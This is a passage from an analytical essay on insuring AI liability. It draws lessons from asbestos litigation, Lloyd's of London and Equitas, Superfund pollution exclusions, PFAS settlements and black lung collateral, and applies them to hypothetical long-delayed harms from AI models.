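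The appeals court upheld the verdict. It held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert, so they had to follow the medical research, test their products and warn users of any danger they could reasonably foresee. Nobody could tell which company's fibres had caused the disease, so each manufacturer that contributed to it was liable for the whole amount. The court took its strict liability rule from a 1964 legal summary. An insurer that priced and sold a policy in 1950 therefore had to pay under a rule that the summary set out 14 years later.

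By April 1982 about 16,000 asbestos lawsuits were pending, and plaintiffs were filing 400 to 500 more each month. That August, Johns-Manville, an American producer with roughly 30 percent of the market, filed for bankruptcy. It could still pay its current bills, but not the claims it expected over the following decades. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) counted about 730,000 claimants by the end of 2002. By then, at least 8,400 defendants and their insurers had spent $70 billion.

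### Which years' insurers had to pay

Keene Corporation, which made asbestos insulation between 1948 and 1972, faced more than 6,000 lawsuits when it asked the federal courts in Washington to decide which of its insurers had to pay. Four insurers had sold it liability policies between 1961 and 1980, and each denied some or all responsibility. The policies covered only injuries that occurred during the policy period, but none defined when a disease that develops over thirty years counts as an injury.

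Within two years, three federal appeals courts gave three different answers to this question:

- In the Sixth Circuit's *Insurance Co. of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations, Inc* (1980), the policies in force while the worker was breathing the dust had to pay. Lawyers call this the exposure trigger.
- In the D.C. Circuit's *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), every policy from the first exposure until the disease became apparent had to pay. This is the continuous trigger.
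- In the First Circuit's *Eagle-Picher Industries Inc v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (1982), only the policies in force when doctors could diagnose the disease had to pay. This is the manifestation trigger.

The Eagle-Picher and Keene policies used nearly the same words, and *Manifestation*, a law review note by Layton, found the facts and issues essentially the same too, but the two companies benefited from different readings. Eagle-Picher had no insurance before 1968, so the exposure reading would have left it to pay for all the earlier years itself, and it argued at trial for manifestation. Keene would have been left with most of the bill under a manifestation rule, because insurers had largely stopped selling adequate asbestos cover around 1976, when thousands of workers had yet to fall ill.

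The judges also disagreed about what an injury is. An expert in the Eagle-Picher case testified that over 90 percent of city dwellers have some scarring from asbestos. The First Circuit reasoned that people with such scars would not say they had an injury or a disease. The D.C. Circuit thought the medical definition mattered less than the fact that Keene had paid for freedom from liability it could not foresee. On that view, an insurer that learns many people will become ill may not use that knowledge to shift the risk back to its customer.

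The court then decided how much each insurer owed by applying the "all sums" rule, named for the policies' promise to pay "all sums" for which Keene became liable. Keene could choose which policy to use, and the insurer it chose could then recover a share from the others.

The rules produce very different bills. Suppose a man installs one manufacturer's insulation from 1960 to 1969, falls ill in 1984 and wins $1 million. The manufacturer had no insurance before 1965. It bought annual policies with limits of $1 million from insurer A for 1965 to 1969 and from insurer B for 1970 to 1974. After that, it could not find insurance that covered asbestos.

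| Rule | Insurer A | Insurer B | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, divided by years of exposure | $500,000 | Nothing | $500,000 |
| Manifestation | Nothing | Nothing | $1 million |
| Continuous trigger, divided by year | $200,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Continuous trigger with "all sums" | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |

Under the last rule, the manufacturer might pick B's policy for 1972. B would pay the full $1 million and then recover half from A, if their policies call for equal shares. If the manufacturer later failed, a claimant who could collect from its insurance would need only one solvent insurer whose policy for a single year covered the claim.

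Hartford, one of the four insurers, objected that this gave Keene cover it had never paid for. Judge Wald, who agreed with only part of the ruling, thought it fair for Keene to bear a share for its uninsured years. The majority did not find that unreasonable, but saw nothing in the policies that made Keene its own insurer for those years. Most later courts have come closer to Wald's position.

The Keene ruling also let the manufacturer collect only one policy's limit for each injury, which is less than some later versions of "all sums" allow. Under that rule, a developer with limits of $5 million a year could recover only half of the $10 million award in 2045.

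Under Keene, however, earlier policies could also have to pay. Suppose the user in the running example had begun talking to the model in 2029, three years before any injury was measurable. If a court treated those conversations as part of the injury, as the D.C. Circuit treated the inhaling of asbestos dust, the policies of 2029 to 2031 would have to pay as well. A developer that stopped buying insurance at the end of 2031 would then still have cover. The argument is weaker for AI than for asbestos, because asbestos fibres lodge in the lung, while a conversation leaves no comparable physical trace for a doctor to find.

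The ruling made an exception for injuries that Keene knew of, or could have known of, before it bought a policy. If a developer's researchers reported in 2033 that long-term use of its model was harming people, policies bought from 2034 might not pay for users already affected by then, but the earlier policies still would.

### Why the reserves kept falling short

For many years, AM Best has published an estimate of what asbestos will eventually cost the American insurance industry, and until recently it had to keep raising that estimate.

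| Date | Estimated eventual cost | What the estimate missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $65 billion | As the main manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers sued companies on the edge of the industry |
| 2009 | $75 billion | Awards and settlements grew, and the lawsuits did not tail off |
| 2012 | $85 billion | New treatments, earlier diagnosis and new litigation tactics kept the final cost open |
| 2016 | $100 billion | Unchanged in December 2025 |

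Claims Journal (2012) reported that insurers were incurring about $2 billion a year in asbestos losses and paying out $2.5 billion. Insurance Journal (2016) reported almost the same figures. Most of the exposure had ended decades earlier, so insurers were recording the $2 billion a year because they had set aside too little for old policies, not because of new accidents.

The present estimate may also prove too low. Intelligent Insurer's *Asbestos loss estimate rises to $100 billion for US carriers* (2016) put the eventual cost of asbestos and pollution together at $142 billion, of which insurers had paid or reserved about $124 billion, leaving a gap of about $18 billion. According to Intelligent Insurer, the gap had shrunk to roughly $4 billion by the end of 2024, $3 billion of it for asbestos. At that pace it will close within two or three years. Unless new losses stop by then, AM Best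 will have to raise its estimate again.

Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking Reserves* (2025) reported that incurred asbestos losses rose by nearly 29 percent in 2024, while reserves fell to $12.37 billion, continuing a decline that began after 2010. Outsiders can do little to check those reserves. The American Academy of Actuaries (2006) noted that insurers' annual filings do not show the number of claims, the diseases or the defendants behind the reserves.

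The forecasting errors are better documented for the Manville trust, which took over Johns-Manville's asbestos claims in 1988. Its finance chief described the forecasts to a Senate committee (Lederer 2005, in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*). In 1983, an expert's central forecast was that 45,000 people would file claims between 1982 and 2009. By 1986, the company's bankruptcy plan was based on 83,000 to 100,000 claims over the life of the trust. The trust received more than 100,000 claims in its first year and 691,786 by September 2005.

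Its later forecasts were no more accurate at first. Two forecasts in 1993 put the number of future claims at a little over 300,000, and one in 1997 put it at 550,000. For the 2001 forecast, the consultants offered eight scenarios, ranging from 748,000 to 2,685,000 future claims, and gave the one closest to their average only a 17 percent chance.

Most of the error lay in claims for illnesses other than cancer. Cancer rates depend on how much asbestos workers inhaled, so epidemiologists can project them from employment records. By 2005, cancer filings were 8 percent below the 2001 forecast. Claims for milder conditions such as scarring depend on who gets an X-ray, how doctors read it and what the courts and the trust will accept. These claims surged when the trust simplified its procedures in 1995 and plunged when it tightened its criteria after 2002. RAND likewise concluded that the unexpected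 growth in claims probably came more from changes in who chose to claim than from extra illness.

Even mesothelioma forecasts relied partly on guesses about how many victims would seek compensation. Biggs (2003), an actuary, told the Senate that her firm had raised its projection because more victims were doing so.

Users of the 1983 forecast overlooked its warning that claims would exceed 600,000 if large numbers of people with only slight changes on their X-rays filed. Something close to this happened. Lederer concluded that extreme outcomes deserve more weight. That advice is sound, but a trust or insurer that had reserved for 600,000 claims in 1983 would have needed far more money than Johns-Manville was offering.

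### What the bankruptcy trusts pay

Under section 524(g) of the American bankruptcy code, a company can move its asbestos liabilities and some of its assets into a trust, which pays present and future claimants. The company survives, and claimants can no longer sue it over asbestos. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, counted 60 trusts set up since 1988, with total assets of about $37 billion.

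A trust has to share a fixed sum between people who are ill now and people who will fall ill in thirty years. It assigns each disease a value and pays every claimant the same percentage of that value. The Manville trust began with about $2 billion, according to Austern (2002), and planned to pay 100 percent. It cut the share to 10 percent after its first wave of claims and to 5 percent in 2001. The share had recovered to 7.5 percent by 2013, according to a Pennsylvania General Assembly hearing record, but later fell to 5.1 percent, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Johns Manville*. The trust values a mesothelioma claim at $350,000, so the patient receives $17,850.

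Most patients worked with several companies' products and can claim from several trusts. The Pennsylvania record lists sample payments for mesothelioma from eight trusts, at rates between 7.5 and 35 percent. Someone who qualified for all eight would have collected $154,680.

A person injured by an AI model would probably have only one trust to claim from. At the Manville trust's current payment rate of 5.1%, a $10 million award in 2045 would pay $510,000, and only if the developer had enough money left to fund a trust when it went bankrupt. Manville's first claimants did much better than later ones, so a similar trust would put people whose injuries develop slowly at a disadvantage through no fault of their own.

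### How Lloyd's of London nearly failed

AM Best's totals are net of reinsurance, so they exclude what American insurers passed to reinsurers abroad. Much of that went to Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups called syndicates sell insurance. Until 1994 the syndicates' capital came entirely from wealthy individuals, the "Names", who shared the profits and accepted unlimited liability for their share of the losses.

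Each Lloyd's syndicate was legally a one-year venture. After three years its members paid the next year's members to take over any remaining claims, an arrangement called reinsurance to close. This worked well when claims arrived soon after a policy was sold. But it also meant that someone who joined in 1980 could inherit, through successive handovers, asbestos claims on policies that earlier members had sold to American manufacturers in the 1940s. The price of each handover depended on an estimate of claims that nobody had yet made. When underwriters could no longer estimate a year's remaining claims, they left that year open, and its members could not resign from it.

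Syndicates also reinsured one another against large losses. In a ring of three syndicates, A, B and C, each might keep $10 million of every claim it receives and pass on the rest. A $100 million loss reaches A, which passes $90 million to B, which passes $80 million to C, which passes $70 million back to A. By the time the ring has absorbed the loss, its members have received claims totalling $550 million. A has paid $40 million, although it may have believed that it could lose only $10 million. Something similar happened at Lloyd's, on a far larger scale, after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988. This spiral mostly multiplied losses from sudden disasters, but those losses reached the market in the same years as the asbestos claims.

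Lloyd's lost about £8 billion on its business from 1988 to 1992. Many Names lost their savings, and some lost their homes. A group of them sued, alleging that Lloyd's had recruited new members to dilute asbestos losses it knew were coming, but the English courts rejected their fraud claim.

In 1996 Lloyd's set up a company called Equitas to reinsure all the syndicates' liabilities from 1992 and earlier. Names paid a final premium, and most accepted a £3.2 billion settlement funded by Lloyd's and others. The syndicates could then sell new policies without the burden of the old claims. But reinsurance does not cancel the original promise to policyholders, so they could have pursued the Names again if Equitas had run out of money.

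### How Equitas sold its liabilities

A company that will owe uncertain sums over several decades can pay another company to take on those debts. The first company hands over its reserves, often with an extra payment, and the second manages the claims and pays them up to an agreed limit. The second company hopes to pay out less than it received plus what it earns by investing the money.

In 2006, Equitas transferred about $7.1 billion in cash and securities to Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate. In return, a Berkshire insurer promised to pay up to $13.9 billion in future claims and costs, about $5.7 billion more than Equitas then expected to need. Invested at 5 percent a year with no withdrawals, $7.1 billion would grow to $13.9 billion in about 14 years. Berkshire could therefore pay out much more than it received and still profit, as long as the claims came slowly. This also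 gives a company that takes on old claims a reason to settle them late.

The first stage of the deal, in 2007, was reinsurance, so the Names remained legally liable. In 2009 the High Court in London approved a transfer of their liabilities to a new company, and the deal allowed for up to $1.3 billion of extra cover. The transfer freed the Names under English law, but a court in the United States, where most of the asbestos claims arise, might not treat it as binding.

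Berkshire's payments were capped at $15.2 billion. If the old claims came to $17 billion, the other $1.8 billion would fall first on whatever assets Equitas still had, and then on the policyholders, mainly companies with asbestos liabilities of their own. If those companies had failed too, the people they had injured would go unpaid. The sale made this much less likely but couldn't rule it out, because no buyer would accept unlimited liability.

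An insurer with AI policies from 2027 might want to sell them in the same way in 2035. Equitas could give a buyer decades of claims data and epidemiologists' models of the disease's future course. The AI insurer would have eight years of claims data, almost all of it on harms that surface quickly. A buyer would probably demand a high payment for taking on the policies and a low cap on its liability, or decline.

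### How far AI resembles asbestos

Insurers could misprice AI risk much as they mispriced asbestos, most clearly through broad policy wording. Keene's insurers never intended to sell thirty years of asbestos cover, but their policies did not exclude it. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, describes the same danger in older cyber and technology policies. It adds that when privacy or copyright law changes, people can sue over training done years earlier, and those claims can fall under policies whose sellers never considered them. Borel similarly exposed policies from the 1950s to claims that their sellers had not considered.

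The science is a much worse match for AI. Mesothelioma is strong evidence of asbestos exposure, and no known AI harm is such clear evidence that a model caused it. Asbestos also stayed the same for decades, so researchers could learn about a worker's exposure in 1965 from a colleague's in 1935. A chatbot's behaviour can change with each version, so researchers may learn little about a 2029 model by studying the 2027 one. The researchers of 1965 could examine a union's members and roughly estimate their dose from their years in the trade. Chat logs could serve the same purpose only if developers kept them.

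For insurers, this may mean that fewer claims succeed, but those that do would resemble the asbestos claims that forecasters got most wrong. Psychological injury has no measurable dose, and its definition changes with medical opinion. The number of people who claim will depend on publicity, screening and the evidence courts accept.

Even so, by 2016 American insurers had paid $98.1 billion for asbestos and pollution, much of it under policies that had expired decades earlier. Because the claims arrived slowly, the industry could pay about $2.5 billion a year for asbestos out of current income and investments. It could not have paid $100 billion in one year. In that respect, a long-tail loss is easier to pay than a heavy-tailed one of the same size, provided the insurers stay in business.

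Claims Journal's *Rand Study* (2005) reported that claimants received 42 cents of each dollar spent on asbestos litigation. Defence costs took 31 cents, and claimants' lawyers and related expenses took the other 27. On spending of $70 billion, claimants' share comes to about $29 billion.

The asbestos record gives some support to Abraham and Sharkey's case that AI is insurable, since the insurance industry absorbed one of its worst mistakes and survived. But insurers paid because courts held them to broader promises than they had meant to make, and they stopped making those promises once they understood the cost. Frontier developers have had only a few years of broad cover, whereas asbestos manufacturers had bought decades of it before insurers added exclusions. Insurers are already adding exclusions for AI, before anyone has claimed for harm that surfaced long after deployment.

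## Pollution: retroactive law and the failure of exclusions

American insurers began excluding pollution from ordinary liability policies in 1970, and in 2026 they were still litigating what the exclusion means. In between, Congress made companies pay to clean up waste that many of them had dumped legally decades earlier. The companies claimed on their old policies, as asbestos manufacturers had, and the exclusion often failed to protect the insurers.

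### Liability for dumping that had been legal

Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, usually known as Superfund, in December 1980 to deal with sites contaminated by hazardous waste. The Environmental Protection Agency can clean up a site and bill the responsible parties, or make them do the work. Those parties are the site's present owners and operators, those who owned or ran it while waste was arriving, the companies that produced the waste, and any transporter that chose the site (Acton, 1995, *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act*, Congressional Budget Office testimony). A trust fund pays when none of them can.

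Their liability is unusually broad:

- It is strict, so a company that took every reasonable care still has to pay. Dixon, Drezner and Hammitt (1993), in *Private-Sector Cleanup Expenditures and Transaction Costs at 18 Superfund Sites*, point out that some companies had even held a government permit for the disposal.
- It is joint and several, so the government can collect the whole bill from any one party unless that party shows that its share of the damage is separate. The party that pays can then sue the others.
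- It is retroactive, so it reaches dumping from before 1980.

According to the EPA, the government need only show that the site contains waste of the same type as the defendant's. It doesn't have to trace particular barrels to the defendant.

Suppose a manufacturer sent 5 percent of the waste at a licensed dump in 1965. In the early 1990s the EPA expected an average cleanup to cost $31 million, so the manufacturer's proportional share would be $1.55 million. If every other company that used the dump has closed, the manufacturer can owe the full $31 million.

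Old dumping accounted for most of the cost. Acton estimated that 70 percent of Superfund liability could come from activities before 1981, and 95 percent from before 1987. Some of the dumping was illegal at the time. EPA site managers thought that illegal activity had definitely or probably caused the contamination at 35 percent of non-federal sites, while researchers at Resources for the Future, a think tank, put the figure at 10 percent.

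### Why no insurer could have priced it

Asbestos claims came late because the disease developed slowly, but an insurer in 1950 could have learned of the danger from medical journals. The delay in Superfund claims came from the law. An insurer in 1965 could have known exactly what its customer was burying and still have had no basis for pricing the cleanup liability, because Congress had not yet created it.

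Like Superfund, the strict liability rule in the Borel case was newer than many of the policies that had to pay under it. But the rule made compensation easier to win for a kind of injury that courts already recognised, whereas Superfund could bill a company for contaminated land even if nobody had fallen ill.

Cheek (1989) made the insurers' case in *Insurance Issues Associated with Cleaning up Inactive Hazardous Waste Sites*. As an executive at the insurer Crum & Forster, he had an interest in the outcome, but his account of the pricing problem is hard to fault. Insurers set prices and reserves from past claims, and they had none for Superfund cleanups. When the bills came, they could not charge their 1960s policyholders more. They could not recover the costs from new customers either, because regulators tie prices to recent losses and competitors without old policies would have undercut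 them.

Even after 1980, estimates of cleanup costs were almost useless for setting a price. Dixon and colleagues drew on a University of Tennessee study to estimate $30 billion to $120 billion for the non-federal sites on the EPA's priority list. Cheek thought the total could exceed $1 trillion if the list grew from 1,275 sites, its size at the end of 1991, to 15,000. But his own assumption of $30 million to $50 million per site gives a total of only $450 billion to $750 billion for 15,000 sites.

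Early claims gave little warning of later costs. A GAO survey of pollution claims that insurers closed in 1986 found that payments were generally still low, but GAO cautioned that these payments might not indicate the eventual cost.

A legislature could also make liability for AI harms retroactive. The federal bill introduced in 2025 would apply to harm that occurred before its enactment. Suppose an insurer selling cover in 2032 expects one injured user in fifty to prove that the developer was negligent. In 2040 a new law removes the need to prove fault, including for models already released, and one in ten wins. The same injuries now produce five times as many awards, and the insurer must pay them up to the limits of its 2032 policies. An insurer selling claims-made cover could instead leave the market in 2041.

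### Sixteen years of "sudden and accidental"

Before 1970, standard liability policies had no pollution exclusion. Insurers then introduced one, with an exception for pollution that was "sudden and accidental". The law firm Reed Smith (2001) noted that insurers did not offer a lower premium when they asked Pennsylvania's regulator to approve the exclusion. It entered the standard form in 1973. RT Specialty's *The Elusive "Pollution" Definition in the CGL Policy* explains that the last three words of the nearly 100-word clause, "sudden and accidental", caused the trouble.

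A burst tank is plainly a sudden event, but many old dumps had leaked for years, and insurers argued that a slow leak could not be sudden. Policyholders replied that "sudden" can also mean unexpected, and that nobody had expected the leaks.

Courts disagreed about what the phrase meant. After waste from a landfill in Jackson Township, New Jersey, seeped into the wells of 97 families, a court read the phrase as "neither expected nor intended", which restored cover for slow leaks. Another New Jersey court treated each family's contaminated water as a separate occurrence, so an insurer with a limit of $1 million per occurrence could have owed $97 million. The First Circuit found the phrase unambiguous in 1984 and refused cover for pollution from a company's regular business. The highest courts of South Carolina and Rhode Island later found it ambiguous, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2009),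 and courts usually read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour.

Law Gazette reported that Judge Grimes of Florida first sided with the policyholder, Dimmitt, then changed his mind in the same case, which turned the decision in the insurer's favor. He explained that he had relied too much on the clause's drafting history, and perhaps subconsciously on a preference for making insurance companies bear such losses.

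Because so much depended on the state, companies sued all their insurers at once. Cheek counted 270 insurers in Shell's case and 240 in United Technologies' suit over policies spanning 37 years.

In the mid-1980s, the Insurance Services Office dropped the exception, and in 1986 it issued forms with an exclusion that PropertyCasualty360's *A Discourse on the Pollution Exclusion* (2023) calls "nearly absolute". The exclusion defined pollutants as practically any irritant or contaminant, including smoke, soot, chemicals and waste. A "total" version followed in 1988.

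| Policy sold | Standard wording | Cover for a slow leak |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | No pollution exclusion | Possible |
| 1970 to 1985 | Excluded unless "sudden and accidental" | Depends on the state |
| From 1986 | Nearly absolute exclusion | Rare |

The new wording worked for new pollution. Acton predicted that if Congress repealed liability for acts before 1987, disputes between companies and insurers over Superfund would almost disappear, because the later policies were clear enough. But the new wording didn't change policies already sold, and decades later lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg were still advising companies to look for cover in their policies from the 1970s and 1980s.

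Even the "absolute" exclusion led to repeated litigation. Beveridge & Diamond's *Beware of "Absolutes"* (2018), written from the policyholders' side, argues that insurers described the exclusion to regulators in the 1980s as much narrower than they later claimed, and that it should not bar product claims against pesticide manufacturers. Illinois courts apply the exclusion only to "traditional environmental pollution", and the state's highest court did not decide until January 2026 whether that includes emissions that a government permit allows.

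The case concerned a plant in Willowbrook that sterilised medical equipment. Residents alleged that more than 35 years of ethylene oxide emissions had caused cancer. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled for the insurer, forty years after insurers introduced the exclusion's wording. Honigman's *Illinois Supreme Court Finds Pollution Exclusion Applies Regardless of Government Permit* quotes its holding that a permit "has no relevance in assessing the application of a pollution exclusion". The Third Circuit had reached the same result under Pennsylvania law a few weeks earlier, as Insurance Law Alert's *Third Circuit and Illinois Supreme Court Each Hold That a Pollution Exclusion* (2026) reports. In March a federal appeals court applied the Illinois ruling to a dispute over tens of millions of dollars in defence costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *AIG Win in Sterilization Pollution Row Cemented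 by Appeals Court* (2026).

### How much went on lawyers

The best-known figures on insurers' Superfund spending come from *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton, Dixon and colleagues, 1992), a RAND study of four insurers and five very large industrial companies. It examined their spending, mostly between 1986 and 1989, and separated cleanup costs from transaction costs, meaning the cost of settling who was responsible. It included state-programme and voluntary cleanups as well as federal Superfund sites.

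In 1989 the four insurers spent $72 million, 88 percent of it on transaction costs, mainly legal fees. The industrial companies spent $31 million, 21 percent of it on transaction costs. If the four insurers were typical, the insurance industry spent $410 million on transaction costs that year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Costs of Superfund Lawsuits Stir Up Calls for Change*.

The 88 percent was measured when most of the cleanups had barely begun, and lawyers start work before engineers do, so it is not the final cost of the system, though people often quote it that way. For claims that the insurers had already closed, the share was 69 percent. At the three sites where cleanup was complete, it was only 7 percent of the industrial companies' spending. Three sites are too few to generalise from, and four insurers is also a small sample.

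The follow-up by Dixon and colleagues covered 108 smaller companies at 18 sites. About a third of those with more than trivial costs had spent money on disputes with their insurers, and 12 percent had received a payment. Insurers reimbursed only about 8 percent of the companies' spending. But these payments were over six times what the companies had spent on the disputes, which helps explain why the companies kept suing.

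*Fixing Superfund* (Dixon 1994) combined the two studies and estimated that 36 percent (about $4 billion) of the roughly $11.3 billion that private parties spent at Superfund sites up to 1991 went on transaction costs. That left 64 cents of each dollar, more than the 42 cents that reached asbestos claimants. Dixon expected the share spent on disputes to fall to between 23 and 31 percent by the time the cleanups were finished.

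Cheek had warned that if most courts sided with policyholders, the cost would almost certainly bankrupt every major American liability insurer. That did not happen. AM Best's 2016 estimates imply that pollution will eventually cost about $42 billion, less than half as much as asbestos.

### The specialist market that followed

A separate market emerged to sell some of the cover that ordinary policies had dropped. Its main product is pollution legal liability insurance, which a company typically buys for named sites. Before quoting a price, the insurer reviews the site's history and environmental reports, and may ask for soil or groundwater tests. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *You Want to Build What Where* (2001), a guide for mining companies, describes policies that insurers tailor to each customer and lists the cost of this investigation among the drawbacks.

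Pollution insurance policies can pay for injuries to neighbours, damage to their property, cleanup and legal defence. Many also cover old contamination nobody knew about when the policy began, which makes them useful to someone buying a former factory. They generally exclude contamination the customer knew about and deliberate breaches of environmental law. Many now also exclude PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals.

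The cover is normally claims-made, with limits often in the tens of millions of dollars and terms of up to about ten years. A buyer who takes out a ten-year policy in 2027 can claim for a buried tank it discovers in 2035, but not for one it discovers in 2045. An AI policy on the same terms would end in 2037, eight years before the claim in the running example.

Inspection is also limited, because an insurer can test only for hazards it knows about. Few people buying or insuring a factory in 1990 would have tested the groundwater for PFAS. Similarly, an AI insurer in 2027 could check whether a model gives dangerous medical advice, but it would not know to test for a psychological injury that researchers first describe in 2038.

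The market also depends on customers choosing to buy. According to FindLaw's *Environmental Coverage Under Comprehensive General Liability Policies*, an older guide to New York law, most businesses exposed to environmental liability had not bought separate cover.

### PFAS

Manufacturers used PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) in stain-proof fabrics and firefighting foams. The chemicals persist in soil and drinking water because they don't break down naturally, and the EPA has linked them to higher cancer risks. The diseases appear late, as they do with asbestos, and the law has changed, as it did with Superfund.

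In November 2026 the manufacturer 3M committed $7.35 billion to settle almost all of 115,000 to 120,000 personal injury claims related to PFAS, according to *3M Commits $7.35 Billion to Settle PFAS-Related Claims* (Roeder and Willmer, 2026). That averages a little over $60,000 per claim, though payments will vary. In 2023 the company had agreed to pay public water suppliers up to $12.5 billion over 13 years. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that remaining claims over contaminated water could cost another $15 billion. In June 2026 the chemical company Chemours agreed to pay $450 million over illegal discharges, according to *Chemical Maker Chemours to Pay $450M to Settle 'Forever Chemicals' Case* (Daly, 2026).

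3M will pay the injury settlement over nine years, with about a fifth due in the last two years, and will pay a separate settlement with New Jersey over 25 years. The long schedules make the settlements easier for 3M to afford, but claimants depend on the company staying in business. A frontier developer that had already closed could not offer such a schedule.

The EPA designated two PFAS chemicals as hazardous substances under Superfund, which exposes companies to cleanup costs for releases from before the designation. SEJ's *Court Upholds EPA Rule Forcing Polluters To Pay For PFAS Pollution* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the rule in August 2026. Coverage lawyers told Law360 that the ruling left both policyholders and their insurers exposed.

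How much insurers should hold in reserve for PFAS depends heavily on how old policies were worded. Suppose the chemicals leaked steadily from a factory into a town's groundwater from 1960 through 2000, and the owner, which bought standard policies throughout, now owes $41 million. A court that spreads the loss evenly assigns $1 million to each year. The ten policies from the 1960s have no pollution exclusion and could owe $10 million. The sixteen from 1970 to 1985 could owe $16 million or nothing, depending on how the state's courts read "sudden". The owner probably bears the $15 million for 1986 through 2000 itself. An insurer that sold all the policies would have to reserve between $10 million and $26 million, even if nobody disputed the science.

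Disputes over newer policies are also reaching the courts. In July 2026, four insurers in the CNA group asked a federal court in Ohio to rule that they owed nothing to a textile company facing a PFAS lawsuit (Romero, 2026, *CNA insurers ask court to end PFAS coverage for textile company*). They rely on an absolute exclusion, but the company also has an endorsement, an added clause, that restores cover for pollution that is "accidental" and meets a seven-day condition. Conditions like this usually require the policyholder to discover the release within days, which replaces the dispute over the meaning of "sudden" with a fixed time limit.

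In another 2026 case, an Ohio federal judge ruled that an insurer did not have to defend a lawsuit by firefighters. According to Law360's *Firefighter Suit Sparks New Insurer Defense For PFAS Claims*, the judge relied on a clause that excluded "any" bodily injury arising from the policyholder's operations, rather than on a pollution exclusion. Neither case settles how courts elsewhere will treat PFAS.

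### What pollution suggests about AI exclusions

An AI exclusion, like the 1986 pollution exclusion, can't apply to policies that insurers have already sold. Frontier developers hold few such policies, so the AI exclusion will probably protect insurers better than the pollution exclusion did.

Insurers should still expect years of litigation over the wording. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes the Insurance Services Office's optional exclusion for injury "arising out of" generative AI, defined as a trained system able to create content or responses. The paper also gives the example of a miscalibrated AI vision system that approves an entire run of defective goods. It is unclear whether the exclusion would apply, because an insurer could argue that "pass" is a response, while a manufacturer could argue that a camera sorting good parts from bad ones creates nothing. If an engineer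 designed an implant with some help from a chatbot and the implant injured someone, a court would have to decide how much help is enough for the injury to arise out of AI.

Courts might settle such questions by looking at what insurers told state regulators in 2026. Policyholders' lawyers have for decades cited insurers' filings on pollution exclusions from 1970 and the 1980s. An insurer that now tells regulators its AI exclusion is narrow may therefore have to defend a broad reading against its own description in 2045.

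Under Superfund, a permit did not protect a company from liability, and in Illinois it did not preserve the company's insurance either. If governments start approving frontier models before release, a developer with an approval from 2027 could likewise be held liable and have no insurance coverage.

The pollution exclusion shifted cleanup costs from insurers to companies but did not lower the cost of cleaning any site. When a company had closed, its share fell to other companies at the same site or to the Superfund trust fund. By 1993, 84 sites had no financially viable party left. AI has no such fund, so if the developer no longer exists, the loss falls on the deployer or stays with the injured user.

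In the insurers' defence, exclusions can come before a workable specialist market, as Lyons notes they did for cyber risks, and pollution partly fits this pattern. Specialist insurers cover new spills and undiscovered contamination at sites they can inspect. But this market developed by refusing to cover known problems and putting an end date on all other cover, and companies have had to seek cover for much of their older pollution under policies from before 1986.

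## Coal and mesothelioma: who pays when the employer is gone

If insurers exclude AI, frontier developers will have to pay late claims themselves. Some American coal companies have done this for decades with black lung, a disease that miners develop after years of breathing coal dust. Federal law makes the company responsible for a sick miner's benefits and lets it pay them directly instead of buying insurance. Three large companies that had chosen to pay directly went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016. They had posted about three cents of collateral for every dollar of benefits they owed.

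### How coal companies insured themselves

A coal operator can buy commercial insurance for its black lung liability or, with the Department of Labor's permission, self-insure. A self-insured operator pays claims from its own funds and posts collateral with the government in case it fails. According to GAO, if the collateral falls short, the federal Black Lung Disability Trust Fund takes over the payments. The fund also pays when nobody can identify a responsible operator. Most of its income comes from a tax on coal, and it borrows from the Treasury when the tax doesn't raise enough.

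The department did not ask large operators for enough collateral to cover everything they would eventually owe. It treated a company's size as evidence that it could keep paying, according to WorkCompCentral's *DOL Moves to Repeal 100% Security Requirement for Coal Operators* (2026). Most large operators therefore posted collateral for fewer years of benefits than small ones did. A large company is less likely to fail next year than a small one, but its size is little evidence that it will survive the next thirty years, and if it fails, it leaves more sick miners behind.

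GAO compared the collateral of the three bankrupt companies with the liability that moved to the fund:

| Operator | Collateral at bankruptcy | Estimated liability transferred | Collateral per dollar of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Natural Resources | $12 million | $494 million | 2.4 cents |
| James River Coal | $0.4 million | $141 million | 0.3 cents |
| Patriot Coal | $15 million | $230 million | 6.5 cents |
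| Total | $27.4 million | $865 million | 3.2 cents |

Alpha's share covered 1,839 beneficiaries, averaging about $269,000 each. If an AI developer posted collateral at the three companies' combined rate and then failed, the collateral would cover about $317,000 of the $10 million award in 2045.

The estimate of what the companies owed was also unreliable. In June 2019 the department put the transferred liability at between $313 million and $325 million, but by January 2020 it had raised the figure to $865 million. The department told GAO that miners were winning benefits more often, medical treatment cost more, and the earlier figure had underestimated Patriot's future claims. Collateral for the full 2019 estimate would have covered at most 38 percent of the later one. An estimate for AI harms would probably be even less reliable, because black lung is a well-known disease with decades of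 claims behind it.

The department also did not keep the collateral up to date. In June 2019 testimony, reproduced in Tax Notes, GAO reported that 22 self-insured operators were still mining coal. The department had not regularly reviewed them, and some had posted tens of millions of dollars less than their latest estimated liability.

The miners kept their benefits because the trust fund paid them. The cost moved to the surviving coal companies, through the tax, and to the Treasury. The fund borrowed about $1.9 billion in fiscal year 2019, according to The Columbian, more than twice the liability it had taken on from the three bankruptcies. A coal tax also raises less as the industry shrinks, while retired miners' claims continue.

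### The fight over full collateral

The Department of Labor first proposed that self-insured operators post security worth 120 percent of their liabilities. Scott and Adams (2023), two Democratic members of Congress, supported the proposal as a remedy for moral hazard. They argued that an operator could profit from ignoring limits on coal dust and leave the public to pay for the resulting disease. The final rule, announced in December 2024, lowered the requirement to 100 percent and phased it in. Operators could keep using existing tax-exempt trusts for black lung claims, but the rule barred new ones.

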